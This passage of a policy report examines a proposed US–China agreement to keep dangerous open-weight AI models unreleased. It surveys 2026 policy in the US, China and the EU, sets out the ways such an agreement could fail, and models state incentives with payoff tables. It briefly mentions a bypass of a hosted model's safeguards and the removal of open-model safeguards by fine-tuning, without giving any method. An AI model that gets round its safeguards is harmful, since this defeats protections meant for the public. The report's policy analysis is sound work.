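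Such an exercise would show whether the laboratories' scores differ in a predictable way, which nobody has yet tested across rival countries. It would not reveal the true ceiling, because every laboratory might miss the same method. The states would also have to repeat it as models and training techniques changed, just as seismologists needed separate corrections for different kinds of rock. The British and American institutes have already tested K3 together, and its weights are now public. They could repeat that test with fine-tuning and invite a Chinese laboratory to work on the same files.

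## Whether states would sign and keep a release agreement

Even a shared estimate would be useless if governments did not want a release rule, or dropped it as soon as one of their own companies had a valuable model that failed it. In late 2026 the American government supports open weights and exempts them from its voluntary safety tests. China's leaders promote open release as part of their foreign policy. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful open models to test them, but has set no capability level above which the weights must stay private.

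### American policy

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary testing scheme for advanced models. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. Officials use a classified test of cyber capability to decide which models the scheme covers. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), nothing in the order authorises a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release or distribution" of AI models. A release rule could not rest on this order, though Congress could still pass a law requiring a licence.

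Two months later, at a closed meeting on 4 August, White House officials told the leading AI companies that the scheme would not cover open models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) cites people familiar with the plan who said that an open model could still face tests later if its abilities jumped. By then anyone who wanted the weights would have them, and the company couldn't withdraw them the way it can withdraw the closed models that the scheme covers.

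The administration also objects to model oversight on principle. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* quotes a social media post in which the White House said such oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The free-speech argument has some precedent. In the 1990s the American government required a licence to publish encryption software online. A federal appeals court ruled against the requirement in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), but it withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the Constitution's protection of speech covers source code. The argument is harder to make for weights, because programmers write source code partly for other people to read, while nobody reads a model's weights,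 which can number 2.8 trillion. A developer would still probably challenge a release rule in court, and the government would need good evidence of danger to defend it.

Export law has treated published weights leniently too. A rule from January 2025 put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control but exempted any published weights. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, the Commerce Department judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks at the time. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

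The government has been much stricter with one hosted service. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company said this had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

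Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing the problem down. But if a narrow way round a hosted model's safeguards justified a shutdown, it is hard to see why the government would decline even to test models whose safeguards anyone can remove. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 in the afternoon and announced the shutdown the same day, but no letter to Moonshot could shut down Kimi K3.

### The reaction to Kimi K3

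Moonshot's release of K3 in July made open weights a political issue in Washington. The model shook investors' confidence in the American lead and raised doubts about the billions companies were spending on data centres. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of acquiring advanced Nvidia chips illegally and of copying abilities from American models through distillation. Officials considered procurement limits, security warnings and other ways to discourage American firms from using Chinese models without banning them, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions.

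The US government has done little of this. By late November it had taken no punitive action against a Chinese AI company, but it was considering a rule that would make American companies say on their websites when they use Chinese models, according to CNA's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The Department of Homeland Security has ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, according to *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. CNA also reports that one US government website had been running an Alibaba model.

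American businesses have come to rely on these models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a November congressional report on why. In August, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, handled 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, measured in tokens. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. The report mainly warns about dependence on China, and its recommendations include building up American open models. Uren finds its account of the security risks vague because it warns that ordinary tests might miss problems but doesn't identify any such problems.

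Two House committee chairs want to bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese open models, and to give American developers of open models more computing power. A White House official told Reuters on 24 November that the administration's policy was "strong support" for open weights, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. All these measures depend on the developer's nationality, so they would restrict a harmless Chinese model but not an American one that fine-tuning could turn into a serious weapon.

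Commercial interests divide the industry. Nvidia sells more chips when many companies run their own models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote a letter against "premature restrictions" that Microsoft and Palantir co-signed. Anthropic sells access to closed models and refused to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that capable open models could help people make biological weapons from public information, and he wants mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* falls between these positions. It calls a ban a terrible idea but rejects exempting open models from safety duties. A release rule with a high threshold would fit that position, but no American official has proposed one.

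### Chinese policy

Xi Jinping gave the main statement of Chinese policy on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The first of his four points was to encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing (Xinhua, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance*, 2026). The phrase about open source comes from a 2017 plan, written before modern language models existed, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading Xi's first point as approval of every release. Xi's second point was to keep AI secure and controllable, and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster concludes that the leadership wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to trade one against the other.

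Observers have predicted since early 2025 that the government would eventually make companies keep their strongest models closed. But companies have continued to release weights, including those of K3, GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro after Xi's speech. Webster has no doubt that the government could stop a release, by law or by other means, so he infers that officials did not find the risk of these models unacceptable. That is a reasonable inference about the models already out, but it may not hold for a stronger one. If the government can block a release quietly, it could also keep to an agreement without passing a new law.

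China gains a good deal from releasing models openly. Open releases have put Chinese technology into companies' work around the world, and may bring business to Chinese cloud providers. They attract investors and staff to start-ups. They also suit developers that are short of chips, because customers run the models on their own hardware. Beijing also uses openness to argue for its own vision of global governance (Zheng 2026, *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*). An agreement that kept the strongest Chinese models private would take away some of these benefits.

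Webster doubts that dissidents with open models would worry the Chinese government much, since China's internet is heavily monitored and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks a growing cyber threat to Chinese interests could well change the government's mind. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, guidance that a standards committee first issued in 2024, already treats open models as a source of risk, because flaws in a base model can spread to products built on it.

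China has also promoted an international organisation for AI cooperation, based in Shanghai. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports Xi's message that developing and governing AI should be a global effort. The organisation could host shared tests or train evaluators from countries that have none. But it would be an awkward place to negotiate limits on release, because China presents it largely as a way to spread the technology, and the United States would be reluctant to accept rules from an institution its rival founded.

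### European duties on open models

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a release rule. It exempts providers of free, open-source general-purpose models from some paperwork, but not if the model carries systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including with adversarial testing, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act also applies to foreign providers that put their models on the European market.

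The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For a published model, a recall would mean removing the official download page. The Act does not specify any dangerous capability that would make publication unlawful, so a provider could test a model, describe the risk, take some measures and then publish.

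A developer can also try to avoid Europe. Tencent's licences for several of its open Hunyuan models exclude users in the EU, but anyone can still copy the files. European rules would therefore influence companies that want European customers, but would do much less to limit what European attackers can download.

### What the November talks produced

Trump and Xi agreed in September to start a regular dialogue on AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements, which match except for the name they give the technology. Both governments promised another exchange on AI's risks and benefits in or by November.

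On 10 November, before the meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said that the US and China would exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would have been a natural first step towards a release agreement. But a week later nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

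The leaders' meeting on 19 November had modest results. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that China promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting and that the American government had not yet published its own. Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI. No written statement from the talks contains that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. According to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, Trump told NBC that they had agreed on the need for minimal safeguards but, when asked what these were, said they had not gone into definitions.

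None of these accounts mentions open weights. Trump also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology during the visit, and his Commerce Department had tightened controls on chips for China only three days before the meeting. The two governments were due to meet again in December. They now have a forum where they could discuss a release agreement, but neither has publicly asked for such an agreement.

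### Deterrence or a check before release

If the two governments did sign, a breach would usually be obvious, because publishing weights makes them available to strangers. A foreign laboratory could download the file, confirm that no testing body had approved it and start testing it the same day. Few breaches of arms agreements leave evidence this good. But the other government could not undo the breach, and the same dangerous file would be circulating in its own country.

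The parties to an agreement could try to deter breaches by committing in advance to penalties, such as excluding the developer's products, cutting off its chips or suspending cooperation. Penalties work best against a company with customers abroad. They are weaker against a government that has decided releasing the model is worth the penalties, and they cannot deter an accidental release.

The alternative is to require a check before publication. Large hosting sites could refuse any big new model that lacks a certificate from an agreed tester, and each state could forbid its companies to publish without one. This would stop careless and impatient developers. A determined developer could still use a file-sharing network, where nobody screens uploads, so the penalties would be needed to enforce the check. The agreement should also require long notice of withdrawal, so that a government could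 not leave and let its company publish immediately.

### Ways the agreement could fail

**Theft and leaks.** A model that fails the test is the kind a spy or criminal would want, and the agreement would require its developer to keep it private. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its first LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. K3's released weights occupy 1.4 terabytes, and a thief could copy them out in about 19 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection. If the developer limited all outgoing traffic from the machines holding them to 10 megabits a second, the transfer would take 13 days, long enough for its staff to notice.

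If several parties tested a model, thieves would have more places to steal it from. If five organisations each held a copy and each had a 2% chance of having it stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be nearly 10%. After a leak, hosting sites could block files with the same hash as the stolen one, but a slightly altered copy would get through. The most useful remedy left would be a quick warning, so that software companies could start repairing flaws. The incident channel between the United States and China could carry such warnings if both sides agreed that a leak counts as an incident.

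**Anonymous release.** A company, or a government acting through one, could post a model anonymously. Few organisations have the hardware to train a model the size of K3, so there would be few suspects. Investigators could also compare the model's weights, and the way it splits text into tokens, with those of earlier models. Some developers watermark their files. When a stranger posted an unnamed model in January 2024, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a watermarked version of one of the company's older models. Identification would be harder if the publisher had altered the weights first or trained a smaller model on another model's answers. Governments could penalise whoever the evidence points to, but they would have to act without being certain.

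**A developer outside the agreement.** An agreement between the United States and China would cover most leading models at first, but not Mistral's, and limiting American and Chinese releases would give developers elsewhere more to gain from releasing their own. A release from outside would be as visible as any other, but the parties' best chance to act would come before it, because training a frontier model takes chips that a few companies make and cloud services that governments can regulate. Khawam argues that export controls can still work on open models if governments apply them at points like these. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, similarly restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and membership grew until every country had joined.

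**Private sharing.** A government could give a model that failed the test to an ally or an armed group without publishing it. An agreement that covered only publication would not forbid this, and there would be no public file to reveal it. Other states might learn of the transfer from intelligence, or by recovering the weights from a seized computer and comparing them with a registered hash. Far fewer people would have access than after a public release, but they would have a use in mind for the model. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bans its nuclear-armed members from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone, and a release agreement could include a similar clause. The clause would mostly serve to justify a response after other states discovered a transfer.

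**Deliberately weak tests.** A state could let its own laboratory test half-heartedly and certify a dangerous model. Other states could repeat the test after publication, but they would still find it difficult to prove bad faith. Using the earlier invented figures, suppose a state reports a best score of 52, allows three points for what its testers missed and expects the best score to rise by a point a month. By that estimate, nobody should score above 57 after two months. If a foreign laboratory reaches 66, the testers may have cheated or may have overlooked a good method.

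A single gap of this kind is weak evidence of dishonest testing, but a series would be much stronger evidence. If honest testers fell that far short on one model in ten, three such results in a row would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. The agreement could then require foreign testers to certify the state's next models instead of letting the state do it. The parties should agree on this at the start, because the state concerned is unlikely to accept it afterwards.

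### When both countries would hold back

Whether governments would keep such an agreement depends on what each gains from breaking it. In a simple example, two countries each have a model that is too dangerous to release under the rule. The leader has the strongest closed models and earns money by selling access to them. The follower has fewer chips and wins users by publishing weights, much as China does in late 2026. The values are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

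| Effect on a country | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from publishing alone | 2 | 6 |
| Gain from publishing if the other also publishes | 1 | 3 |
| Loss of users and influence if only the other publishes | 3 | 2 |
| Harm once any dangerous weights are public | h | h |

The harm to each country, h, includes domestic attacks by anyone who uses the weights. It is the same whichever country publishes, and a second model of similar ability does not increase it. If neither country publishes, each scores zero. If only the follower publishes, it scores 6 − h and the leader scores −3 − h. The next table gives every outcome for h = 4 and h = 8.

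| Choice | Leader (h = 4) | Follower (h = 4) | Leader (h = 8) | Follower (h = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the leader publishes | −2 | −6 | −6 | −10 |
| Only the follower publishes | −7 | 2 | −11 | −2 |
| Both publish | −3 | −1 | −7 | −5 |

When the harm is 4, the follower does better by publishing, whether or not the leader publishes. It scores 2 instead of 0 if the leader holds back, and −1 instead of −6 if the leader publishes. The leader would prefer to hold back if the follower did too, but it expects the follower to publish, so it publishes as well and loses 3 instead of 7. Both countries end up worse off than if both had held back. Signing an agreement would not change this by itself, because the follower would gain by breaking it.

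When the harm is 8, each country prefers not to publish as long as the other doesn't. But if either expects the other to publish, it should publish too, since the harm will happen anyway and publishing lets it keep its users. A treaty is most useful in this case, and it needs only enough inspection and openness for each government to believe that the other is complying, without heavy penalties.

The table also explains an argument common in Washington. Commentators in Just Security write that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. This is the row where only the follower publishes, the leader's worst outcome in both cases. It is a good argument against unilateral restraint, but it does not apply to an agreement that both states keep. A commentary in Lawfare rejects the broader claim that America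 can't risk regulating because China will not. Whether that claim holds depends on h, which neither government has tried to estimate in public.

The leader's figures may make the United States look more likely to keep an agreement than it is. An administration that wants American open models to compete with Chinese ones evidently sees a large gain in publishing. If the leader gained 6 from publishing alone, as the follower does, it too would break an agreement when the harm was 4.

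### What would change the follower's choice

The follower's view of the danger matters most. In the example, it holds back once it expects the harm to its own country to exceed 6. A serious attack on Chinese hospitals or banks by someone using a Chinese open model would probably do more to persuade Beijing than any foreign argument. Bessent has complained that attackers already use "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But the harm may fall unequally. If the follower expected a harm of only 2 at home while the leader expected 8, the follower would publish and most of the harm would fall on the leader. Joint research on how these models could hurt both countries might narrow that gap. Pathogens would be a better subject for it than hacking because they cross borders easily.

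When the harm alone is too small to make the follower hold back, penalties can make up the difference. With a harm of 4, any certain penalty above 2 would be enough. If investigators had only a 30% chance of tracing an anonymous release, the penalty would have to be about 7. The follower must also believe that the leader would impose it. American officials have threatened Chinese AI companies with sanctions since July without applying any, which weakens the credibility of a treaty that relies on sanctions.

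The follower might also hold back if it could earn more by keeping its models private. Chinese developers publish partly because they lack the chips to serve all their customers. With more chips, a company like Moonshot could sell access to a model that failed the test, and would gain less by publishing it. If the follower's gain from publishing alone fell from 6 to 3, it would hold back even with a harm of 4. The United States is instead tightening limits on China's access to chips. Its rules of 16 November also restrict Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centres. More chips would help China train stronger models and compete with American companies, so the American government would have to decide that a release agreement was worth those disadvantages, and it currently shows no sign of doing so.

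Other countries also affect the choice. Suppose the harm is 8, the leader holds back, and a developer outside the agreement might publish an equally dangerous model. If it does, a follower that held back loses 10, while one that published loses 5. The follower should publish once the chance of an outside release exceeds two in seven, or about 29%. An agreement between two countries could therefore collapse because of a third country, even if both wanted to keep it.

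The countries will face the same choice with each generation of models, which makes an agreement easier to keep. With a harm of 4, a follower that breaks the agreement gains 2 at once. If the leader then publishes every later generation too, the follower loses 1 each time. Let w be the weight the follower gives to the next round compared with the present one. The follower gains nothing overall by breaking the agreement if w/(1 − w) is at least 2, so w must be at least two-thirds. New flagship models now appear every few months, so the next round comes soon. But a government that expects its rival's policy to change with the next election, or thinks that one more release would win the market permanently, will give the next round a weight below two-thirds.
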